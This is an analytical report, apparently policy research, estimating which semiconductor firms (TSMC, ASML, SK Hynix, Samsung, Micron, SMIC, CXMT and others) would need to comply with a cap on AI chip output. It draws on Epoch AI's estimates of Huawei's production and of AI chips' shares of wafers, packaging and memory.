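The inspection market is also concentrated. The American company KLA has more than half of it, and Japan's Lasertec is the only firm that sells machines for checking EUV photomasks with EUV light. These checks matter because a flaw in the mask repeats on every die. Lasertec is probably a weaker chokepoint than its monopoly suggests, because a fab that lost access to Lasertec's machines could inspect masks with electron beams or ordinary ultraviolet light, or print test wafers and look for repeated defects. The fab would work more slowly and miss more flaws, but it would still make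 chips.

### Tools for stacking and testing memory

To make HBM, a memory maker thins its DRAM wafers, stacks the dies and bonds them under heat and pressure. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea is the best-known supplier of the bonding machines. It competes with Hanwha, Singapore's ASMPT and Samsung's own toolmaking subsidiary, Semes. Japan's Disco makes most of the grinders that thin the wafers. Japan's Advantest and the American company Teradyne dominate chip testing.

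More firms make these tools than make EUV machines, but refusing to sell more HBM bonders would limit the growth of AI chip production with little harm to other industries. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, while EUV machines also print phone chips. Several bonder makers would have to refuse together, and Samsung could still buy from its own subsidiary.

More firms are starting to supply packaging tools. In 2025 ASML shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging, which it says is up to four times as productive as existing machines. Packagers can use older types of lithography machine for this work because the wiring between dies is much coarser than the circuits inside them.

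### Design software

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation software, which lays out the circuits and checks that a particular foundry can make them. According to Lin, US-based suppliers, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, have 96 percent of this market. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from companies such as Arm, which is British. According to the OECD, Arm, Synopsys and Cadence together have more than 60 percent of the software market and 70 percent of the market for circuit blocks.

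Withholding software would limit production only slowly, because foundries can keep making every chip whose design is finished. It would also be hard to enforce. Lin notes that software and licensed designs are easier to transfer than physical equipment, and that the US lead has not kept China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries from designing logic chips. A company that lost its licence could be tempted to run an unlicensed copy of the software, which isn't possible with an EUV machine.

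### Materials with few sources

Roughly half of the world's photoresist comes from Japan, according to rootnodes. Japan's share is much higher for the resists used with EUV, which come mainly from JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm. No single firm controls the supply, so a cutoff would require several to act together.

Other materials go into the substrate, the small circuit board underneath the dies and memory. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film that separates the substrate's layers of wiring. A woven glass cloth inside the substrate keeps it from warping when the chip heats up. Large AI packages warp more than small ones, so they need glass that expands very little. Another Japanese firm, Nittobo, makes most of that glass.

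Either company could disrupt AI chip production, but their monopolies are probably less durable than ASML's. Sekisui Chemical already sells a rival film, and other glass makers are trying to qualify their own low-expansion cloth. These rivals' main obstacle is approval, because a chip designer has to test a new material for months before using it in an expensive package. Factories also need time to expand. If supplies of the original material stopped, designers would accept an imperfect substitute much sooner than they would today.

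### New machines, upgrades and service

ASML has sold about 300 EUV machines since 2018, and this year's capacity should bring the total to roughly 365 by the end of 2026. If ASML then stopped selling them, chipmakers would go without about 195 new machines over the next two years. At the end of 2028 they would still have the roughly 365 machines, about a third fewer than planned.

Even then, the shortage might not affect AI chips. The largest US designers used about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so they could increase their use about eightfold by taking wafers from other buyers. If their wafer use grew as fast as AI computing power, 2.5-fold a year, they would not reach that limit until 2028. Wafer use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips get more computing power from each wafer.

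A sales stop would also have to cover upgrades. ASML's current standard machine handles 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, and ASML has been upgrading older machines in customers' fabs to the new specification. Eleven upgrades add as much capacity as three new machines, provided the rest of the fab can process the extra wafers. Service and upgrades together brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 they brought in about €8.5 billion, based on quarterly figures from ASML and Nordqvist.

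Withdrawing service would affect current chip production. Lithography machines can last for decades, and about 95 percent of those ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but they need continual support. To keep a model from the early 1990s running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign electronic parts that suppliers no longer make and recover knowledge from engineers who are retiring. EUV machines need far more support. Tin from the light source gradually dirties the nearest mirror, and the device that produces the tin droplets wears out.

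Without replacement parts, output would probably start to fall within months. Nobody knows how fast, because no chipmaker with EUV machines has lost ASML's support. A fab could keep some machines running longer by taking parts from others. ASML also warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other firms. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of grey-market upgrades to older DUV machines in China, where export controls restrict some support. DUV machines are much simpler than EUV machines, so these reports are weak evidence that a fab could keep EUV machines running without ASML.

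The effect of withholding materials is easier to estimate. A wafer needs fresh photoresist for every layer, so a fab that ran out would have to stop work on half-finished wafers as well as new ones. AI chip shipments would end about 16 weeks later, just as they would if the foundry itself stopped work. If substrate materials ran out, shipments would end after about 8 weeks. Existing stocks would lengthen both delays. Photoresist keeps for only months, which limits stockpiling, but the glass cloth used in substrates keeps much longer.

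All of these measures except the refusal to sell HBM bonders would badly hurt other industries, because a fab without service or photoresist can't make phone or PC chips either. Suppliers would do better to make continued service conditional on a chipmaker's compliance than to cut everyone off. A chipmaker that broke the cap would then be risking its whole business for extra AI chips.

### Why a list of sole suppliers overstates the count

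ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf, Lasertec and Ajinomoto each have a monopoly or near-monopoly. Applied Materials and Lam Research share one market, and Tokyo Electron and Screen share nearly all of another. That makes nine companies, and ASML's single-source suppliers would add many more. A cap doesn't need all of them, and each additional company is only another place where it could be applied, because one effective refusal to supply is enough to stop a hold-out.

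Some of these firms also duplicate each other's effect. Zeiss and Trumpf affect chip production through ASML's machines, so if ASML refuses to supply hold-outs, their agreement does not further reduce supply to hold-outs. If ASML broke its promise, though, they could stop it from building new machines. Ajinomoto would be a more independent backup, because a hold-out would need its substrate film even if it had all the EUV machines it wanted.

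Where several firms sell the same kind of machine, the number that must comply depends on how much the others could supply. If Applied Materials and Lam Research stopped selling conductor etchers to hold-outs, Tokyo Electron and Hitachi would still have 16 percent of the market. They could sell all of those etchers to hold-outs, which would be more than enough for a group with a tenth of the world's fabs. ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, so it could block the hold-outs' expansion by itself. To reduce their current output, it would also have to stop servicing the machines they already have.

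## Chip production inside China

Chinese companies can make some AI chips without TSMC, the three large HBM makers or EUV machines, so if China stayed outside a cap, they would be the largest source of uncapped supply. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the leading Chinese AI chips. SMIC makes logic dies for them, and the memory maker CXMT is trying to produce HBM.

All Chinese designers together will probably deliver between 1.1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the quarterly extrapolation used earlier holds, world output will be around 30 million, so China's share would be roughly 4 or 5 percent. Much of China's output depends on foreign parts that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

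### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated in September that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, about a quarter of Nvidia's total, with the average Huawei chip about a seventh as powerful as the average Nvidia chip. The full report by Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, a ratio of just under 4 percent. The ratio rises to 6 percent with the high end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

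Epoch AI treats memory as Huawei's scarcest input and works from there to chips:

computing power = (usable memory / memory per chip) × H100-equivalents per chip

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory could equip. For example, Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before US export controls ended those sales. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's chips of late 2024 and 2025 used roughly 120 million gigabytes of that, assuming a fifth of packages failed. At the same failure rate, the remainder would equip about 280,000 more Ascend 910C chips, which have 128 gigabytes each. HBM smuggled in 2025 would equip another 150,000.

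The table shows Epoch AI's chip counts for 2026. The H100-equivalents follow from its totals and the chips' specifications.

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
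| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Without foreign memory, Huawei would have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Three-quarters of those would have been 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the stage when a model reads its prompt. That stage needs a lot of computing but less memory bandwidth, so slower memory is enough. Like Groq's chips, the 950PR could fall outside a cap that covered only HBM.

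The 910C also depended on foreign-made logic dies. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, and a teardown of the 910C reportedly found TSMC dies next to Samsung or SK Hynix memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp*, this stockpile of dies kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025. The 950 series relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, so a cap that began later would mainly have to limit Chinese parts and any foreign parts still being smuggled in.

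Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese firms produce, which would put the national total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure of 1.5 million comes from shipment counts, in which Huawei has a smaller share.

### Why counting chips gives a larger share

According to a report by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters saw, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to data centres in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent of shipments, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Huawei therefore shipped about 60 percent of the chips from these five Chinese suppliers. If the others' chips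 were as powerful as Huawei's, the five would make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

IDC counts 84 percent as many chips shipped by Huawei as by Nvidia, but Epoch AI puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips below 4 percent of Nvidia's. Much of the difference arises because IDC leaves out Nvidia's sales outside China. With those included, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. The rest of the difference arises because Huawei's chips are less powerful. Epoch AI's totals imply an average of 0.59 H100-equivalents for a Huawei chip in 2026, compared with 3.9 for an Nvidia chip.

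Even within China, IDC's count does not show whether Nvidia or Huawei supplied more computing power. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If they were all H20s, Nvidia's 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100s, less than a third of Huawei's 340,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, Nvidia would have supplied about twice as much computing power as Huawei.

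Estimates also conflict. TrendForce forecast that all foreign suppliers together would have only 21 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026), but IDC gave Nvidia alone 34 percent in the first half. Some reports count dies instead of chips. RCR Wireless News' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* mentions a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, which might be as few as 800,000 chips because each 910C chip contains two dies.

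Still, IDC's figures fit Epoch AI's fairly well. Huawei's 572,000 chips in the first half are 38 percent of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects for the whole year. The first half of 2025 made up about the same share of Epoch AI's figure for that year.

H100-equivalents probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI chip deficit*. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. In 2026 the chips it can make with Chinese HBM have about 0.5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output but 1.4 percent of the bandwidth.

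### SMIC's logic dies

Without EUV machines, SMIC must use repeated DUV exposures, which raises its costs and lowers its yields. TrendForce (2025) relayed estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 33 percent of the dies might work. American Affairs describes pressure on SMIC to push its ASML machines beyond their intended limits to make Huawei's chips.

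Sources disagree about whether SMIC's best process belongs to the 7-nanometre or 5-nanometre class. Transistor density is a clearer measure. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's leading mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, and expects the twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

Poor yields make Huawei's chips expensive, but they don't currently seem to limit how many it can make. Huawei cut the size of its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably to improve yields. A wafer has room for roughly 140 of the smaller dies, and each chip uses two. If a third of the dies work, a wafer provides enough for 23 chips, and the million or so 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 4,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity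 at 7 nanometres and below to be 45,000 wafers a month.

If SMIC used all 45,000 wafers for the 950 and a fifth of packages failed, it could supply about 10 million chips a year, or 5 million H100-equivalents. SMIC would have to stop making advanced phone chips, and Huawei would need several times as much memory as it has now. The figure is only a rough ceiling, but it means a sudden improvement in China's memory supply could quickly raise AI chip output.

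Adding logic capacity would be slower. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the output of Chinese toolmakers at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Low and colleagues expect Chinese DUV machines capable of 7-nanometre production to enter large-scale use only in the mid-2030s. Until then, SMIC can expand its 7-nanometre capacity only with imported machines.

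### The EUV prototype

China has a prototype EUV machine. Asia Times, citing Reuters, says that engineers completed it in early 2025 and that it fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light. Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. They built the machine partly with components from older ASML machines, according to StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project targets semiconductors*. In August 2026 James reported that the machine had still not made any chips.

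The main technical problem in building a Chinese EUV machine is the optics. China has struggled to match the precision of Zeiss's mirrors, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The light source is also difficult. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented one that it says contains 90 percent Chinese components. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Some suspected that such announcements were meant to attract funding or weaken the case for export controls.

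The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Neither date is for volume production. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and commercial chip production with them began in 2019. If China also took 13 years, counting from early 2025, it would reach commercial production in 2038, close to the late 2030s that Low and colleagues use as the starting point for their forecasts. China could move faster by copying ASML, but an EUV fab seems very unlikely to add much to Chinese output before 2030.

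### Chinese HBM

In August 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* relayed a report that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. T-Head and Cambricon were testing it. In October, CXMT was preparing to start regular production even though as little as 20 percent of its output was usable, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) put the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of HBM.

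*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei was nevertheless shipping what it calls its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer. This HBM could come from early production at CXMT or XMC, from smugglers, or from both. A cap enforced by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would reduce the supply if the HBM is foreign. If it is Chinese, the country's memory makers are further ahead than public reports suggest.

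Downing's report casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM would equip 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Each 950DT uses four HBM stacks, so Chinese makers would have to deliver about a million working stacks this year. If they delivered none, Huawei's total would still be about 760,000 H100-equivalents, down from 880,000.

The timing of the expansion is a larger source of error. Epoch AI treats the available figures for CXMT's HBM capacity as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These two assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. The figures for smuggled memory are even less reliable. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative.

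### Which Chinese firms a cap would have to add

| Step | Firms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | No EUV; low yields |
| HBM | CXMT and XMC; later perhaps JHICC and Swaysure | Low yields; little experience with stacking |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian | Larger packages fail more often |
| Design | Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon | Access to memory |

SMIC is the most important of these firms, because every chip needs a logic die, while Huawei's 950PR does without HBM. Another Chinese foundry with enough DUV machines could in principle learn SMIC's process, so a cap would have to cover any that did. CXMT matters almost as much as SMIC because it probably makes the 950PR's memory as well as most of China's HBM. XMC is much smaller, and Epoch AI assumes it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

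Packaging is less likely to limit China's chip production. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for decades, and Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength for China. Export controls still don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies directly on top of each other. Chinese firms are newer to stacking HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that slow assembly and warped stacks could limit supply even if CXMT makes good memory dies.

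### Output to 2030 and beyond

Epoch AI's projection depends mainly on how fast CXMT expands. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, and assumes Huawei's share of the HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent as other designers buy more. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If the other designers got as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM, China's total would be about 1.4 million.

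Those figures leave out chips with slower memory, like the 950PR. Huawei's plans to 2029 include no other such chips, but it could change them if HBM stayed scarce. The figures also leave out smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei could get at home in 2028 would raise its output to about 11 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

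Epoch AI's rough and deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 has Chinese firms starting 2 million memory wafers a month and using 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. But if governments capped world output at about 30 million H100-equivalents, the 2026 level, Huawei's output in this scenario would equal 40 to 60 percent of the cap. China's share stays small in Epoch AI's projection partly because Nvidia keeps growing, which a cap would prevent.

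The scenario may well overstate Huawei's output. Under another estimate that Epoch AI cites, Chinese firms would start 1.4 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, which would reduce Huawei's output to between 8 and 13 million. Epoch AI also had to guess the specifications of the chip Huawei will be making. Logic production could also limit output, since 12 million H100-equivalents is more than twice the rough ceiling on what SMIC's present capacity could produce. SMIC would have to add capacity, or Huawei would have to get much more computing power from each wafer.

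Huawei hopes to increase transistor density by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use this in an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030 and to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Epoch AI doesn't project output for 2031, and it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Stacking would also use more of SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of stacks of two such dies will work. At the same defect rate, only about 1 percent of stacks made from the largest AI dies would work. Huawei could raise that share by using smaller dies or testing them before bonding, but each stack would still need at least two good dies.

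## Calculating the smallest set of firms a cap needs

TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node capacity, but a cap that bound only TSMC would not necessarily stop 90 percent of AI chip production. How many chips the firms that don't comply could produce depends on who makes each input and how much of it AI chips use. Epoch AI has published detailed estimates of the amounts used.

### How much of each input AI chips use

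Epoch AI started with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold in 2025, which it inferred largely from revenue and average prices. It added chips that Nvidia and AMD had built but not yet sold, using the inventories on their balance sheets. It then worked out how much logic, packaging and memory those chips needed, allowing for failed dies and packages, and divided each amount by the world's supply of it.

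| Input | Supply available for 2025's chips | How Epoch AI estimated supply | Share the four designers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | TSMC's revenue from each process, divided by wafer prices and scaled up for other foundries | About 12% |
| CoWoS wafers | 580,000–625,000 | Analysts' year-end figures for monthly capacity, with steady growth assumed in between | Over 90% |
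| HBM | $31.6 billion | Micron's estimates of the whole market | Over 90% |

To allow for production time, Epoch AI counted supply from before the chips shipped. For logic, the period was about September 2024 to August 2025.

The calculation needs numbers that companies mostly don't publish, such as wafer prices, yields and the price of memory per gigabyte. Epoch AI gave each uncertain number a low, a most likely and a high value, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks a random value for every number, more often one near the most likely value, and calculates the designers' shares. Epoch AI says it did 10,000 runs. The published share is the median result, and the confidence interval covers the middle 90 percent of results.

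The simulation picks each number independently, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's chip sales, for instance, then Nvidia's estimated shares of logic, packaging and memory are all too high. In about 5 percent of runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible. Still, outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, and Epoch AI put it at 187,000. The largest disagreement is over Google's TPUs in 2024, for which JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI 51,000, possibly because JP Morgan included other chips that Broadcom helped to design.

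Epoch AI has since revised its results to about 90 percent of HBM, 87 percent of CoWoS and 10 percent of advanced logic. It also gives 80 to 85 percent for CoWoS after TSMC expanded its capacity. With either CoWoS figure, the share for logic is still far below the shares for the other two inputs.

A more important limitation is that the CoWoS figures show only how much of TSMC's packaging went to the four designers, and leave out anything that Intel, Samsung or Amkor could package. Epoch AI describes the figures as shares of global capacity, but its *AI chip components documentation* defines CoWoS wafers as TSMC's.

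### What other foundries could make without TSMC

Epoch AI does not estimate hold-out supply. The estimates below are the author's own arithmetic, based on a simple ratio:

hold-out supply, as a share of current output = hold-outs' share of an input / AI chips' share of that input

Suppose TSMC had stopped making AI dies in 2025, but foundries with 10 percent of advanced-node capacity had refused to join it. The four designers used about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers, or roughly 400,000, and the hold-outs could have made about 335,000. If the hold-outs had switched every wafer to AI, they could have supplied 10/12, or 83 percent, of the dies. If AI used 10 percent of advanced wafers, which is Epoch AI's revised figure, they could have supplied all of them.

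The result depends heavily on TSMC's exact share. If TSMC had 95 percent of capacity, the hold-outs could have replaced 42 percent of the dies. If it had 85 percent, they could have replaced all of them with wafers left over.

Intel's production points towards the lower end of that range for TSMC. TechSpot reported in July 2026 that Intel was making about 30,000 wafers a month with its newest process, 18A, almost all for its own products. That is 360,000 a year, or about 8 percent of world output at the late-2025 rate, before counting Samsung's wafers.

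The answer for packaging is very different, even at the same market share. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. It gives advanced packaging a score of 8,100, based on TSMC's 90 percent share. A 90 percent share of advanced logic would score at least as high. But the index doesn't account for what else a hold-out's factories are making. AI chips use nearly all advanced packaging, so packagers with the other 10 percent could handle only about a tenth of current AI chip output.

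If TSMC had withdrawn in 2025, the loss of its packaging would have reduced AI chip production far more than the loss of its logic fabrication. Samsung and Intel might have made 83 percent of the dies, but most of those dies could not have been packaged without TSMC's CoWoS.

### Redesigns and yields

Moving every wafer to AI would take much longer than the ratio suggests. The hold-outs would have to drop their other customers, and Intel would have to stop making its best PC processors. Designers would also have to adapt their chips to a new process, which TrendForce's figures suggest takes one to three years.

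Money would not be the main obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry Hopes to Gain Clients As Chip Designers Ease Geopolitical Risks* gives an estimate of around $540 million for the cost of a 5-nanometre-class design. Most companies could not afford to pay that twice, but the four designers spent about $52 billion on chip components in 2025.

Tesla's experience at Samsung gives a better idea of the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, Tesla's AI6 chip is about six months behind schedule and should reach volume production in late 2027, more than two years after the two companies signed the contract. Nvidia might move faster if it had lost its only foundry, but it would be designing a much larger chip.

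Until new designs were ready, Samsung could make only the AI chips it already had orders for. The best-documented order is Groq's. TrendForce's *Samsung Groq Orders May Jump ~70% to 15K Wafers* (2026) put it at about 15,000 wafers, or 4 percent of what the four largest designers used in 2025. So a cap on logic might hold for its first year if only TSMC complied.

That advantage is shrinking as designers prepare chips for Samsung. *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced joint research and production of next-generation chips with Samsung. Amazon and Google are also considering Samsung, according to *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026). These companies want more supply and a second source, but each design they finish for Samsung would also be ready for it to manufacture if TSMC joined a cap and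 Samsung did not.

Samsung has limited room for them. In August, Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year* that its factories were running at 70 to 80 percent of capacity. Its 4-nanometre lines were full until the end of 2027, so it was offering customers 5-nanometre production instead. Samsung expects demand at 8 nanometres and below to exceed its capacity in 2027, according to Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*. It is adding lines, and its new fab in Taylor, Texas, is meant to reach about 50,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the fab alone could produce about 600,000 wafers a year, 50 percent more than the four designers used in 2025.

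Lower yields would reduce the number of usable dies. Samsung's yield is reportedly near 55 percent at 2 nanometres and has passed 80 percent at 4 nanometres, the latter according to Shaik (2026), *Samsung's 4nm chip manufacturing process reaches an important milestone*. If those figures come from phone-sized dies, they are too optimistic for AI chips. When defects fall at random and 80 percent of small dies work, only 41 percent of dies four times the size will work (0.8 to the fourth power). Designers can make some faulty dies usable by including spare circuits and switching off the defective parts.

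In 2025, Design & Reuse relayed a report that AMD had decided against making GPUs on Samsung's 4-nanometre process because it doubted the process was stable enough. If 75 percent of TSMC's dies worked and only 50 percent of the hold-outs' did, the hold-outs' 83 percent would fall to about 55 percent, which is still far more than most caps could allow.

### AI's growing share of advanced wafers

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts that AI will use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, so the share for AI chips alone is lower.

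AI's share of all advanced wafers is smaller than its share at 3 nanometres, because phones and PCs still use many 5-nanometre-class wafers. In late 2025 TSMC was making 3-nanometre wafers at a rate of about 1.6 million a year, and *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng 2026) reported a target equal to about 2 million. AI's 60 percent share of those wafers would be 1 to 1.2 million a year. If AI chips also use about 400,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre class, AI chips and their servers take roughly a third of the world's advanced wafers in 2026.

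As AI's share grows, hold-outs can replace less of it. The table shows how much of current AI chip output they could make the dies for (author's calculation).

| AI's share of advanced wafers | Hold-outs have 5% | Hold-outs have 10% | Hold-outs have 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (2025) | 42% | 83% | All |
| 33% (rough estimate for 2026) | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 50% (possible in 2027) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
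| 86% (if every advanced line resembled 3 nanometres in 2027) | 6% | 12% | 17% |

Another calculation gives a similar result for 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones could yield about 1.5 million Google TPU v7s, or roughly 14 per wafer. At that rate, 335,000 hold-out wafers would yield 4.6 million TPUs, equivalent to 10.6 million H100s. That is about a third of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents the world will produce in 2026.

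So TSMC is becoming a tighter chokepoint for logic even if its market share never changes. But the hold-outs' wafers make up a smaller share of AI production only because AI production has grown. If governments capped output at its 2025 level, the 2025 row would still apply.

### One, two or three memory makers

Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, so the table uses Counterpoint's market shares for the second quarter of 2026 to measure what hold-outs currently supply. The last two columns show what they could supply if they converted ordinary DRAM lines to HBM (author's calculation).

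| Makers that comply | Hold-out supply today | If hold-outs double their HBM | If hold-outs convert every DRAM line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 50% | 100% | Over 100% |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | 18% | 36% | About 80% |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Only Chinese HBM | Only Chinese HBM | Only Chinese HBM |

The last column relies on an estimate from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research service, that HBM will take up 22 percent of the three makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026. If Micron's proportion is similar, converting all its lines would multiply its HBM output by about 4.5. Micron alone could then supply most of the world's current HBM, much as Samsung and Intel could have supplied most of the logic in 2025.

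It could not do so quickly. DRAMeXchange expects the three makers to raise HBM's proportion from 22 to 30 percent during 2027, in a market where customers will buy almost everything the makers can produce. At that pace, Micron's 18 percent would become about 25 percent in a year, not counting any new fabs. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that Micron trailed its rivals in meeting the speeds Nvidia wants for HBM4.

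High DRAM prices also make conversion less attractive currently. HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, and Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM had become roughly as profitable as HBM. But if SK Hynix and Samsung complied with a cap, designers would bid against each other for Micron's HBM, and Micron would earn far more from each wafer it converted.

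Hold-outs could also put less memory in each chip. An H100 computes about as fast as an H200 but has little more than half the HBM. If designers went back to H100-like amounts, Micron's 18 percent of HBM could equip about 32 percent as many chips as the entire HBM supply could at H200-like amounts. These chips would be worse at running large models, but they would still count in full toward a cap measured in H100-equivalents.

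A cap that is meant to last therefore needs all three makers to comply, even if it aims to stop only 80 percent of output.

### The minimum sets

The next table gives the smallest number of firms that would have to comply to stop a given share of output (author's calculation). It assumes that firms that don't comply use only their current equipment and have had time to redesign their chips. Foundries could then switch all their advanced wafers to AI, but memory makers and packagers could not exceed their current output without new tools.

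TSMC has 90 percent of advanced logic capacity, Samsung and Intel have 5 percent each, and AI uses a third of the total. TSMC also has 90 percent of packaging capacity. Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor split the rest equally, though the equal split is a guess. Chinese firms make 4 percent of world output unless they comply.

| Where the cap applies | Output counted | Stop 80% | Stop 90% | Stop 95% | Stop 99% |
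|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Outside China | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logic | Worldwide | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| HBM | Outside China | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| HBM | Worldwide | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Packaging | Outside China | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Packaging | Worldwide | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Every step the firm performs | Outside China | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Every step the firm performs | Worldwide | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

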